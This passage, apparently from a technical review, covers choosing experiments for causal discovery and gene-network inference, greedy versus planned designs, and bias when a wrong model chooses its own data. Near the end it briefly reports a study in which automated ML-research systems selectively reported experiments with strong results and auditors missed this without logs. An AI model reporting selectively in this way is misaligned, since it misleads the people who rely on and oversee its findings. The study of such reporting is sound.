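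A causal graph represents one possible answer by drawing an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Most methods assume that the arrows never form a loop. Even then, three genes allow 25 different graphs, as Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) note in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*. Three of them are:

- X → Y → Z
- X ← Y → Z
- X ← Y ← Z

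Under all three, the genes are correlated, but among cells with the same level of Y, knowing X does not help predict Z. Graphs that imply the same pattern of independence form a Markov equivalence class, and observing that pattern more precisely cannot distinguish them. Observation can still rule out graphs in other classes. If the true graph were X → Y ← Z, for example, X and Z would be uncorrelated. With extra assumptions about the shape of the relationships, observation can sometimes reveal the direction too, but that conclusion depends on the assumptions being correct.

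An intervention sets a gene's activity from outside, which cuts the arrows into that gene and leaves the arrows out of it in place. The three graphs then make different predictions:

| True graph | Genes that respond when Y is set | Genes that respond when X is set |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Z | Y and Z |
| X ← Y → Z | X and Z | None |
| X ← Y ← Z | X | None |

If the graphs are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1.58 bits. With noise-free results, setting Y distinguishes all three graphs, so its EIG is the full 1.58 bits. Setting X distinguishes only the first graph from the other two, so its EIG is 0.92 bits. Noise narrows the gap. If the instruments misread each gene's response one time in ten, the EIG is 0.89 bits for setting Y and 0.68 bits for setting X.

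Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, proved a related limit on what can be learned from observation in systems of yes-or-no variables. Suppose two models fit all the observations but disagree about 20 percent of the possible interventions. Under at least one of the two models, any method that relies on observation alone will be wrong, on average, about at least 10 percent of the possible interventions, however much data it has.

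They also give an example from image recognition, in which ink colour was correlated with the digit in the training images. Neural networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited individual digits, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based answers 26 percent of the time. A predictor can therefore make no errors on observed data and still be wrong about the effect of an intervention.

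### How many interventions are enough

Eberhardt and colleagues worked out how many experiments it takes to find the whole graph in the worst case. In each experiment, researchers randomise some of the variables and observe the rest. Randomising a variable shows which variables it affects but hides its own causes, because they no longer determine its value. Each pair of variables therefore needs two tests, one in which researchers randomise only one member of the pair and another in which they randomise only the other member or neither.

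If researchers can randomise only one variable at a time, they need N − 1 experiments to learn cause and effect among N variables. If they can randomise any number at once, log₂ N + 1 experiments (rounded down) are enough.

Each experiment can test many pairs at once, which reduces the number of experiments needed. Suppose there are eight variables, labelled in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises the four variables whose first digit is 1, and the second and third experiments do the same for the second and third digits. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomises only one member. But all three experiments randomise variable 111, so they cannot reveal its causes. A fourth round with no intervention makes it possible to find them.

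Laboratories often can't control half of the variables at once. If they can randomise at most k variables, and k is less than half of N, the number of experiments is:

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂ k

For 1,024 variables, that means 1,023 experiments if k is 1, 111 if k is 32, and 11 if k has no limit.

These results assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which samples reach the study. They also assume that each experiment reveals perfectly which variables are independent, so one "experiment" may require measuring thousands of cells. For systems with hidden causes, Eberhardt and colleagues could only conjecture that N single-variable experiments, or 2 log₂ N multi-variable ones, would be enough to find the causal relations among the measured variables.

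### Choosing the next intervention

The worst case is a graph in which every pair of variables is connected. Most real networks are much sparser, and earlier data usually make some graphs more probable than others. In 2001, Kevin Murphy and, independently, Simon Tong and Daphne Koller used such probabilities to choose the single-variable intervention that should be most informative. Later Bayesian methods follow much the same steps:

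1. Hold a posterior over causal graphs, based on the data so far.
2. For each possible intervention, simulate the results that each graph predicts.
3. Score each intervention by its EIG.
4. Carry out the intervention with the highest score.
5. Update the posterior with the real result, and start again.

In the example with three genes and noisy instruments, the method would set Y. If Z responds and X does not, the probability of that result is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under X → Y → Z, 0.09 under X ← Y → Z and 0.01 under X ← Y ← Z. The posterior probabilities become 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, so one experiment is nearly enough to identify the causal structure.

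The first step, listing every possible graph, is the hardest with more variables, because ten genes allow more than four billion billion graphs. *ABCD-Strategy* (Agrawal, Squires and colleagues, 2019) replaced the full list with a sample. The program resamples the data many times, fits a graph to each copy, and weights the graphs by how well they explain the original data. It then builds a batch of interventions by adding the most informative one at each step, and it can repeat an intervention if more samples of it would help. It can also choose interventions to learn only part of the graph, such as which genes are downstream of a particular gene.

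Choosing interventions well can reduce the number needed. Suppose 15 genes are linked in a chain, and observation has revealed which genes are neighbours but not which one drives the rest. There are 15 possible graphs, one for each possible source. Intervening on the middle gene shows whether it is the source or, if not, which side the source is on. Repeating this with the middle one of those that remain finds the source in at most three interventions, while working along from one end could take 14.

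In simulations with chains of 11 variables, choosing interventions at random barely reduced the uncertainty in a typical run, but ABCD reduced it substantially in every run. On simulated networks of ten genes, ABCD did better than random choice at finding what was downstream of several central genes, but its results varied widely because the data set was small.

An experimenter has to choose what value to set a variable to, as well as which variable to change. *Interventions, Where and How?* (Tigas, Annadani and colleagues, 2022) presents CBED, a method that chooses both. In simulations with 50 variables, choosing the value by EIG worked better than always setting the variable to zero. Building a batch of interventions one at a time took 285 seconds of computing. Drawing the batch at random, with higher-scoring interventions more likely to be picked, took 24 seconds and worked about as well.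 Adding this way of drawing batches to a rival method let it recover the true graph up to four times as fast. On simulated gene networks, however, random selection "still remains a competitive choice", and CBED was significantly better only in some cases, including two networks modelled on the bacterium *E. coli*.

Repeating the whole calculation after every experiment is slow. Amortised methods do most of the computation in advance by training a neural network on many simulated causal systems. The trained network then chooses the next intervention directly from the results so far. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) draws a new simulated system for each training step, and its network needs no further Bayesian calculation when used on a real problem. *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains its network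 by reinforcement learning and reports good choices even on simulated systems quite unlike those in training.

In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper (2026) trained a network on comparisons between pairs of interventions. With five variables, its median error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a Bayesian method given the same number of interventions. With 30 variables, the error was 1.95, compared with 5.80 for random choice. Two other simple rules did no better than random choice. The network also learned, without instruction, to concentrate its interventions on the causes of any variable that has several. All of these networks learned from simulators, so their choices will suit a real system only if it behaves enough like the simulated ones.

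Most of these methods stop when the budget runs out. Khanzadeh and colleagues instead keep a set of candidate models, intervene where the models disagree, and discard those that the result contradicts. They stop when no permitted intervention below a chosen cost would separate the remaining models. If the true model was among the candidates, every remaining model correctly predicts the results of all those interventions, including untried ones. In their main experiment, this took an average of 13.6 edits per image. If the true model was missing, the guarantee could be void without warning. In one test of this case, twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69 percent of the void guarantees.

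### Tests on living cells

*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) tests causal methods on data from real cells. The data come from two large experiments that used the gene-editing technology CRISPR to turn down one gene per cell. One experiment covered about 163,000 leukaemia cells and turned down 622 genes, and the other covered about as many retinal cells and turned down 383 genes. Each method has to return a list of arrows between genes.

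Nobody knows the true graph, so the benchmark compares each method's arrows with databases of known interactions and with data from cells withheld from the method. If a method draws an arrow from gene A to gene B, turning down A should change B's activity, and a larger change gives a higher score. The benchmark also estimates how often a method misses a real effect. Neither test can distinguish a direct effect from one that passes through a third gene.

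In the first results, methods that use the interventions did no better than methods that use only data from undisturbed cells, though in theory they should. GIES, for example, did not outperform GES, its counterpart for observational data, even though GIES had more informative data.

The team then held a public contest, described in *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023), to encourage better use of the interventions. In *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2025), the contest's methods top the statistical ranking, and four of them improve greatly when given data on more perturbed genes. One of the best, Mean Difference, compares each gene's average activity with and without the intervention. The benchmark's own score measures something close to this, which may inflate the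 method's ranking, but the method also did well when checked against the databases.

CausalBench tests how well methods learn from interventions they did not choose. When a method receives intervention data on only some of the perturbed genes, those genes are a random subset. Chevalley and colleagues expect that methods could learn faster if they selected the genes themselves, but they did not test this. A method that gains nothing from extra interventions is unlikely to gain much from choosing them well.

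Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tested when methods that work in simulation begin to fail. On simulated networks of ten genes, two causal methods scored 0.92 and 0.90 out of 1, and Mean Difference scored 0.80. With 40 genes and realistic measurement noise, Mean Difference did best. It also tended to score highest on real melanoma cells. On those cells, the methods disagreed so much that no two networks of all 221 genes shared more than 4.8 percent of their combined arrows, so most of these networks must be largely wrong, although the comparison cannot show which.

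Noise and size are only part of the problem, because real cells also break the assumptions behind many causal methods:

- **Hidden common causes.** Suppose an unmeasured gene drives both Y and Z. The two are correlated, but setting Y does not change Z. A method that assumes no hidden causes may conclude that Z drives Y, which is also false. The stage of a cell's growth can mislead a method in the same way, since it affects many genes at once.
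- **Feedback loops.** If Y activates Z and Z suppresses Y, the true graph has arrows in both directions. A method that forbids loops has to leave one of them out.
- **Imprecise interventions.** A CRISPR tool aimed at Y may also affect another gene, and a method would then credit Y with that gene's effects. The tool may also turn Y down only partly, which leaves Y's usual causes with some control over it. To limit this second problem, CausalBench keeps only interventions that reduce the target's activity by at least 30 percent, where it was measured, and drops cells in which the target is still too active.

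Simulated graphs usually have none of these features, and their designers often generate the data in the way the method assumes. Because EIG depends on the candidate graphs, these problems affect the choice of interventions as well as the analysis.

Some newer methods can handle much larger networks. *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure* (Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues, 2025) reports a network of 788 genes inferred from real interventions. But checking every possible link in a network that size would take more experiments than anyone can currently afford.

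### Replacing interventions with predictions

A predictor can work out what each graph implies about an intervention, but it cannot determine from those calculations which graph is true. Before anyone sets Y in the first example, the right probability that Z will respond is two in three, and further calculation cannot improve on it. A person or a machine has to change Y in real cells and see whether Z responds. King traces the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to Jan Żytkow and colleagues in 1990.

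Some researchers hope that models of cells can reduce the need for this work by predicting the results of interventions nobody has performed. In *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*, adding such predictions to real CRISPR data helped methods miss fewer causal links. Alwani and Wang, in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, tested predictions from four models as substitutes for laboratory screens and found that the predictions exaggerated the effects and made the recovered networks worse. These findings are compatible because a model can apply what it learned from one set of interventions to a similar gene or cell, but is much less useful where nobody has intervened on anything similar.

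Researchers now routinely turn down genes in a dish, which kills or alters only cells. But many of the causes that matter most in medicine act in people, and researchers cannot ethically expose someone to a suspected cause of cancer to see whether a tumour grows.

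## Planning one experiment ahead or many

Most methods for choosing interventions plan only one step ahead and always run the experiment with the highest expected information gain (EIG). This greedy selection works poorly when experiments yield little information separately but a lot together.

Suppose researchers have two yeast strains, each equally likely to be either of two mating types, and want to know whether the strains' types differ. A genetic test reveals one strain's type without error. The researchers can also mix the strains and see whether they mate, but this test gives the right answer only 70 percent of the time. The researchers have time for two experiments.

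| First experiment | Second experiment | Information about whether the types differ |
|---|---|---|
| Type one strain | Type the other strain | 1 bit |
| Mix the strains | Mix them again | 0.22 bits |
| Mix the strains | Type either strain | 0.12 bits |

Typing one strain provides 0 bits by itself, because the other strain is still equally likely to match it or not. Mixing the strains provides 0.12 bits, so the greedy rule starts there. Typing one strain would still provide 0 bits after that, so the rule mixes them again and ends with a total of 0.22 bits. It would never type a strain, however many experiments it had. It would need about 15 mixing tests on average to be 99 percent sure of an answer that two genetic tests, one on each strain, would settle.

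Picking two different experiments at random would do better, averaging 0.41 bits. Sampling experiments in proportion to their EIG, as Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI, would not help, because it never selects an experiment whose EIG is zero.

### Sequential design as a planning problem

To avoid this mistake, a planner has to evaluate whole sequences. The experiments and results so far are the history, and a rule that turns any history into the next experiment is a policy. The best policy is the one that provides the most information after all T experiments:

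total information = entropy before the first experiment − average entropy after the last

*Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) proved that this total equals the sum of the EIGs at each step, averaged over the histories the policy might produce. The greedy rule maximizes each term in turn, but its early choices limit how large the later terms can be.

A planner can find the best policy by working backwards, using the rule:

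value of an experiment = its own EIG + average value of the best experiment to do next

Once the researchers have typed one strain, typing the other is worth 1 bit. With two experiments left, typing one strain is worth 0 + 1 = 1 bit, while mixing is worth 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22 bits. *Action-BED* (2026) derives the ideal policy in the same way, but starts from the practical decision that follows the last experiment and minimises the expected loss from that decision.

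The calculation quickly becomes too large as the plan gets longer. With ten possible experiments and two possible results for each, every step has 20 branches. A plan of five experiments therefore has 3.2 million paths, and a plan of ten has about ten trillion.

### When greedy selection is good enough

Greedy selection is far cheaper, and under some conditions it is provably close to the best. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, begin with a classic result about batches, where the laboratory chooses every experiment before it sees any results. The result requires the score to be submodular, which means that returns diminish. If batch A is part of a larger batch B, adding an experiment x must help A at least as much as it helps B:

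score(A + x) − score(A) ≥ score(B + x) − score(B)

If an extra experiment also never lowers the score, a greedy batch achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible score, or about 63 percent (e ≈ 2.718). For a batch of k experiments, diminishing returns mean that the best batch can't add more than k times what the best single experiment would add now. Each greedy choice therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the gap is left, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37 percent.

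The mating-type example breaks the condition because its returns increase. Typing the second strain gives no information on its own but adds 1 bit to a batch that already includes typing the first strain. The greedy choice gets only 22 percent of the best score.

An information score has diminishing returns if the results are independent once the answer to the question is known. Here they are not, because someone who knew that the types differ could predict the second strain's type from the first's. Whether the condition holds depends on the question as well as the experiments. If the researchers wanted to know both types, the results would be independent given the answer, and the greedy rule would correctly type one strain and then the other.

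When each choice can depend on earlier results, Golovin and Krause require a stronger condition called adaptive submodularity, which means that the expected benefit of an experiment never rises as results come in, whatever they are. Greedy selection then achieves at least 63 percent of what the best adaptive policy achieves. The example breaks this condition too, since the benefit of typing the second strain rises from 0 to 1 bit after the first result.

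Information gain can violate adaptive submodularity in much more ordinary cases. Suppose a theory has a probability of 0.9, and a test of it is right 70 percent of the time. The test's EIG is 0.04 bits. If the first result contradicts the theory, the EIG of repeating the test rises to 0.08 bits, because the theory is now more uncertain.

*Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) therefore analyses greedy information gain directly and proves that the greedy rule is near-optimal in some problems, even with persistent noise, where repeating a test only repeats its error. The proof requires the underlying results to remain separable enough despite the noise, and the paper gives examples where they do not and the greedy rule fails to pick informative tests. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) explains that the guarantee also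 assumes that results are independent given the answer. The mating-type example breaks this assumption, and without it greedy information gain can do arbitrarily badly.

Changing the score can sometimes make the greedy rule work. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, score a test by the pairs of possibilities it breaks up. A pair counts only if its two possibilities imply different answers, and a test breaks it up by ruling out at least one of them. The two strains have four possible combinations of types, which form four such pairs. Typing one strain breaks up three pairs and typing the other breaks up the last, so the returns now diminish. Chen and colleagues adapted this score to noisy tests by reducing a pair's weight instead of removing the pair. Under their rule, typing a strain scores 75 percent of the total weight and mixing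 scores 57 percent, so a greedy planner would type both strains. However, both scores work only when someone can list the possibilities.

Greedy selection usually does much better than these worst cases. Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, studied yes-or-no tests whose results are fully determined by the correct answer. If there is always a test that splits the probability no more unevenly than 90 to 10, the greedy rule can identify one of 1,000 equally likely theories in about 21 tests on average, and no method can average fewer than about ten. On two sets of labelled photographs, the splits were even enough to guarantee that the greedy rule's average number of tests was within 17 percent of the theoretical minimum for birds and within 9 percent for other animals.

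### Experiments that make others possible

Greedy selection is least reliable when an experiment's main benefit is to prepare for another one. Suppose two genes might back each other up. Disabling either gene alone would leave the cell healthy whether or not they are backups, so it would provide 0 bits of information. Disabling both would settle the question, but the laboratory has to build a strain without the first gene before it can remove the second.

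Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, tested this kind of problem in four small simulated environments, where the effect of an action depends on what came before. The first action had an expected information gain of exactly zero in all four. Greedy selection reliably found a separating experiment in two. In a third, its success depended on the order in which the program listed tied actions, and in the fourth it always failed. Searching whole sequences worked in all four.

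Random exploration also worked about as well as planning in these environments, because the necessary sequences were only two to four actions long. Murjani and Patel then put the decisive test at the end of a corridor and varied its length. With eight steps and 25 attempts, the planned experiment typically multiplied the odds in favour of the true model by about 10¹⁵, compared with about 2.5 for random exploration. A planner that looked fewer steps ahead than the corridor's length found nothing.

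They also proved that if a routine never reaches a situation in which two models predict different results, the odds between those models stay the same however much data it collects. For a given pair of models, their program quickly finds the missing experiment and how many steps it takes to reach it. But Golovin and Krause proved that without diminishing returns, no efficient planner can guarantee a good share of the best result on every such problem, even with a much larger budget, unless a standard assumption of complexity theory is false.

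### Training a policy to look ahead

Deep Adaptive Design (DAD) avoids searching through sequences during the experiment. Like the amortised methods for causal graphs, it trains a neural network in advance to act as the policy. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw a theory, θ₀, from the prior.
2. Let the network choose T experiments in turn, and simulate each result as if θ₀ were true.
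3. Score the whole history, and adjust the network to raise the average score.

The score compares θ₀ with L other theories drawn from the prior:

score = log ( P(results given θ₀) / average of P(results given θ₀), P(results given θ₁), …, P(results given θ_L) )

The average score is a lower bound on the policy's total information, because including θ₀ in the average tends to make the denominator too large. The bound gets closer to the true value as L grows. The score cannot exceed log(L + 1), so a score of 10 bits requires at least 1,023 other theories. As with Scientist AI's experiment generator, a predictor could supply everything needed for training, without ever calculating a posterior.

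Foster and colleagues compared DAD with methods that choose each experiment greedily. The table gives the total information in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), and the figures in its first two rows are lower bounds:

| Task | Experiments | DAD | Greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate two hidden signal sources | 30 | 10.93 | 8.78 |
| Measure how much a person discounts delayed payments | 20 | 5.02 | 4.45 |
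| Estimate an infection rate | 4 | 2.11 | 2.08 |

The difference in the last row is within the margin of error. The larger gains cannot be attributed entirely to planning ahead, because the greedy methods had to approximate the posterior after every result. In the first task, a fixed list of 30 locations, chosen before any measurements, scored 8.84. The greedy method could adapt to each result but did no better than this list, so poor approximations probably worsened its performance considerably.

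A smaller test isolates the benefit of planning ahead. One source lies on a line, most likely near zero, and the strength of its signal reveals its distance but not its direction. With two measurements, the exact greedy rule first measures at zero, so its choice of side for the second is a guess. DAD first measures at about −0.4 and then searches to the right of that point. It gained more information in total than the greedy rule.

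DAD is also fast. In the task with two sources, it made all 30 choices in about 0.05 seconds, while the greedy method took two and a half hours. This speed matters in a survey where a person is waiting for the next question.

The original method needs a formula for the probability of each result, experiments whose results are independent given the theory, and settings that vary continuously, such as a temperature. In *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021), Ivanova, Foster and colleagues removed the first two requirements. Their version can learn from any simulator that lets a program calculate how small changes in the settings would change the results. Choosing from a fixed list is still awkward, which *Active Inference with People* (2026) mentions as a possible limitation.

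Reinforcement learning can handle such lists because it needs only a reward for each simulated sequence, in this case the information gained. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* describes methods of this kind, published in 2022 and 2024, as performing strongly. ALINE, a 2025 system, uses reinforcement learning to train one network that both chooses measurements and estimates the posterior. A policy trained this way chooses experiments for their effect on what it can learn later, which makes it more like an agent than a one-step score is.

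A policy trained in advance also has to cover every history that might arise. *Step-DAD* (2025) retrains its policy periodically during the experiment so that it can specialise in the theories that are still plausible. A slow laboratory already leaves time for this computation.

Two papers apply trained policies to narrower questions. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) trains a policy for screening experiments to maximise the information from the whole sequence instead of the next step. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) maximises information about chosen parameters and ignores the others, except where they affect the results. Planning ahead could be especially valuable for such questions, because they can create the same problem as the mating types, where results that each seem irrelevant on their own answer the question together.

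### When the simulator is wrong

Greedy selection can tolerate some errors in its forecasts. If it always chooses an experiment with at least half the benefit of the best one, the guarantee from Golovin and Krause falls from 63 to 39 percent, provided returns still diminish.

Guo measured the effect of wrong forecasts in simulations where each rule could run four tests to identify one of five mechanisms:

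| Errors in the forecasts | Correct with greedy EIG | Correct with random tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% |
| Moderate | 94% | 75% |
| Large | 65% | 50% |

Greedy selection still outperformed random choice, but it was wrong about a third of the time when errors were large. It recalculated its scores after every real result, whereas a policy trained in advance relies on what it learned from the simulator. Retraining the policy during the experiment won't fix this if it uses the same inaccurate simulator.

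Long plans can also fail because they rely on predicted results from experiments that have not been run. Suppose the genetic test for mating type is right only 75 percent of the time, but the simulator models it as perfect. The planner would still type both strains, and the two results would together provide only 0.05 bits of information, less than the 0.22 bits from mixing the strains twice. The test would have to be right about 87 percent of the time for the longer plan to provide as much information as the greedy one. The planner would also assign its answer a probability of 100 percent, although the answer would be wrong in three cases out of eight.

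## When a wrong model chooses its own data

The planner in the last example gave a genetic test too much weight, but its list of theories included the truth, since the two strains either had the same mating type or they didn't. Often the true theory is missing from the list, which statisticians call misspecification. This affects an active experimenter twice, because the experimenter uses the same model to interpret the data and to choose which data to collect. A wrong model can then keep leading the experimenter to experiments whose results agree with the model.

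### A straight line and a curve

Suppose the truth is y = x² for settings x between −1 and 1, but the researchers' model allows only straight lines, y = a + bx. Measurement errors tilt a line least when the points are far apart, so the most informative places to measure are the two ends. The true value is 1 at both ends, so the line y = 1 fits perfectly there, but it also predicts 1 at the centre, where the true value is 0.

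More experiments of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. For this model, the expected information gain (EIG) of a measurement at x is:

EIG = ½ log₂ (1 + V(x) / σ²)

Here σ is the typical measurement error and V(x) is the variance of the model's prediction at x, which measures how unsure the model still is about the line's height there. If σ is 0.1, and a and b each start with a standard deviation of 1, the scores in bits are:

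| Measurements so far | EIG at x = −1 | EIG at x = 0 | EIG at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.83 | 3.33 | 3.83 |
| One at x = 1 | 3.83 | 2.84 | 0.50 |
| One at each end | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

For a straight line, V(x) always curves upwards, so it is highest at one end of the interval, and the rule selects only the ends. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* that V(x) depends on where the earlier measurements were but not on what they showed. The researchers could therefore list every experiment before running the first. After 100 measurements, the model's prediction for the centre is 1.00 with a standard deviation of only 0.01.

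Evenly spread measurements would give a better line, though still a wrong one. It would settle at y = 1/3, with an average squared error of 0.09 over the interval, compared with 0.53 for the line fitted to the ends. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) gives a way to divide up such errors. No straight line can avoid 0.09 of the 0.53, but the other 0.44, or five sixths of the total, comes from where the researchers measured.

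### Active learning bias

Sloman and colleagues call this kind of damage active learning bias. They simulated 1,000 experiments of 100 measurements each, in which the true curve was always quadratic. When the model could express a quadratic or a cubic, choosing measurements by EIG improved its predictions faster than choosing at random. When the model was a straight line, EIG led to worse predictions than random choice. The bias tended to be larger when the true curve was further from the best available line.

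The same pattern appeared in a simulated psychology experiment about gambles. The model assumed that people maximise expected utility, while the simulated people followed prospect theory, which describes real choices better. Questions chosen to be informative again led to worse predictions than random questions.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, describe the problem as a statistical bias, because a model's average error on data it chose is not a fair estimate of its average error on everything else. They correct for this with weights. Roughly, a data point that the rule was five times as likely as average to choose counts for a fifth as much. But the correction works fully only if the rule gave every point some chance of being chosen. If the rule could choose only points at the two ends, weighting them can't show what happens at the centre.

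Farquhar and colleagues argue that Bayesians assume a correct model when they give their old reply that how someone chose the data should not affect what the data imply.

Their weights helped in linear regression but made neural networks slightly worse. Active learning tends to pick unusual cases, which makes a model's error look too large, whereas a big network fits its training data too closely, which makes its error look too small. The two biases partly cancel. *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning* (2025) reports the same harm to neural networks and proposes a different correction that improved them. The bias from active learning is therefore most worrying for models with few adjustable constants, such as the short equations that symbolic regression looks for.

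### Cang's hidden peak

These studies used fixed models, but an AI system that writes its own equations can replace a wrong model. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) tested whether two frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, would do so.

The models had to find an equation for y in terms of three inputs, the third of which had no effect. As the first input increased, y rose and levelled off. As the second increased, y declined smoothly, except for a narrow peak that covered 7 percent of that input's range. At its highest, the peak was 31 times the measurement noise, so a measurement near its centre would be hard to overlook.

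Cang ran 32 paired trials, each with the peak in a different place. Both models started with the same four measured conditions, all outside the peak. In each of 12 rounds, each model proposed up to three equations and chose two new conditions to measure. Its input included its best earlier equations, ranked by a score that rewards a close fit and penalises every extra constant. A trial counted as solved if the top equation at the end predicted new points to within about the measurement noise, which required the equation to include the peak.

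Cang compared the models' choices with two searches that used no equations. Random sampling picks the second input at random. Interval bisection picks the midpoint of the widest gap between the values of the second input already measured.

| Search method | Trials with a measurement inside the peak region | Trials solved |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bisection | 32 of 32 | Not tested |
| Random sampling | 82% (calculated) | Not tested |
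| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 32 (59%) | 7 of 32 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 of 32 (3%) | 0 of 32 |

The smooth equations that fit the starting data made almost identical predictions across the gap where the peak lay. They differed most where the second input was close to zero. An equation needs extra constants to describe a peak's height, position and width, and those constants only worsened its score until a measurement landed on the peak. Before then, the top-ranked equation predicted a peak in fewer than 1 percent of rounds.

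GPT-6.1-Sol tended to measure where its equations disagreed most. At the conditions it chose, its top three equations typically differed by 92 percent of the largest difference available at any condition, compared with 48 percent for Sonnet 5.5. But that largest difference was typically only 0.68 times the noise in one measurement, so GPT-6.1-Sol used most of its budget trying to separate curves that were nearly the same.

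Reaching the peak was necessary but often not enough. Cang ran 32 more trials with Sonnet 5.5, for a total of 64. The model reached the peak region in 32 of the 64 and solved 11. It solved all ten trials in which it measured at least three positions there, one of the five with two positions, and none of the 17 with one. Timing also mattered. Sonnet 5.5 solved nine of the 11 trials in which a strong signal arrived by round 9, and none of the eight in which it arrived later.

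The experiment used a synthetic task with a feature designed to be missed, and the models could not run code or use a calculator. With code, a model could have listed the gaps in its data or simulated what a hidden peak would look like. Interval bisection also had an unfair advantage because it relied on knowing which input carried the peak.

The comparison also doesn't prove that following disagreement caused the failures. Cang did not instruct one model to follow disagreement more or less closely, and the two models differ in many other ways. Both models also chose whole numbers for the second input in about four fifths of their measurements. Sonnet 5.5 reached 19 of the 23 peak regions that contained a whole number and none of the nine that didn't. Still, the explanation is consistent with where the equations disagreed, and random sampling would have reached the peak more often than either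 model did.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Economists have studied similar traps for decades, because people in markets also learn from the results of their own choices. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a situation in which each player's strategy is the best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens as a result. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently, but nobody sees evidence against them. The straight line is an example if the payoff is information instead of money, because measuring at the ends is the best choice for someone who believes the line, and the line is correct there.

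A self-confirming equilibrium can occur even when the true theory is among those people consider possible, if nobody runs the experiment that would favour it. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) extends the idea to people whose theories are all wrong. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, people act optimally given their beliefs, and they believe the theories that best fit the data their actions produce, out of those they consider possible.

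One of their examples is a seller who can charge 2 or 10 for a product and believes that sales equal a − b × price. The true average sales would require a = 42 and b = 4. But the seller only considers values of a from 33 to 40 and values of b from 3 to 3.5. In the only equilibrium, the seller believes that a = 40 and b = 3⅓:

| Price | Sales the seller expects | True average sales | Revenue the seller expects | True average revenue |
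|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 34 | 66.7 | 68 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 2 | 66.7 | 20 |

The two prices look equally good to the seller, who is therefore willing to alternate and in equilibrium charges 10 about once every 36 periods. If the seller charged 10 more often, the best-fitting line would move closer to the poor sales at that price, and the seller would go back to charging 2. The seller therefore keeps experimenting but never learns that 10 is a terrible price.

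Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour settles in such a situation, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) narrowed the possible long-run outcomes to a stricter version of this equilibrium.

Unlike the straight line's mistake, the seller's is already contradicted by the data. Sales at a price of 10 average 2, but the seller expects 6.7. Bayesian updating does not correct this, because it only compares the listed theories with each other, and none of them fits better overall. Comparing the forecasts with actual sales would reveal the mistake immediately.

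### Remedies and their costs

A check for lack of fit compares the model's errors with the known measurement noise and flags errors that are too large. It requires little beyond a few repeated measurements to establish the noise, and Sloman and colleagues recommend such tests. But the check can only use data already collected, so it would catch the seller's mistake but miss the straight line's mistake and the hidden peak.

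Checking a model also requires the results that don't fit it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two systems that automate machine-learning research and found that both favoured experiments with strong test results when deciding what to report. An AI auditor that read only the finished papers detected this and other faults with 51 percent accuracy, about the same as guessing. With the systems' logs and code, it reached 74 percent.

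Some experiments have to be chosen without the model to find its errors in places nobody has measured. Cang recommends spreading early experiments across the widest gaps, then concentrating on any anomaly. If a peak covers 7 percent of one input's range, 15 evenly spaced measurements are enough to guarantee hitting it. A peak equally narrow in two inputs would require 225 measurements, and one in three inputs would require 3,375. A space-filling start is therefore practical only for a few inputs, unless researchers can accept missing narrow features.

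Reserving a share of experiments for random choice is simpler, and it gives every condition some chance of selection, which the weights from Farquhar and colleagues require. But a small share finds little. If each of the 24 conditions in Cang's experiment had a one in ten chance of being chosen randomly instead of by theory, the random choices would have reached the peak in about 16 percent of trials. With a one in two chance, they would have reached it in 57 percent, but half the experiments would have been chosen without using any theory.

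Tang and colleagues try to get more from each experiment by changing the score itself. They multiply EIG by a measure of how well the chosen experiments represent the conditions that matter later, and by another that favours places where new data should offset the model's built-in error. In three simulated problems, including choosing when to take blood samples after a drug dose, the combined score led to better predictions than EIG or random choice. But the method requires knowing which conditions will matter later, and there is no principled way to choose its extra settings, which affect each other.

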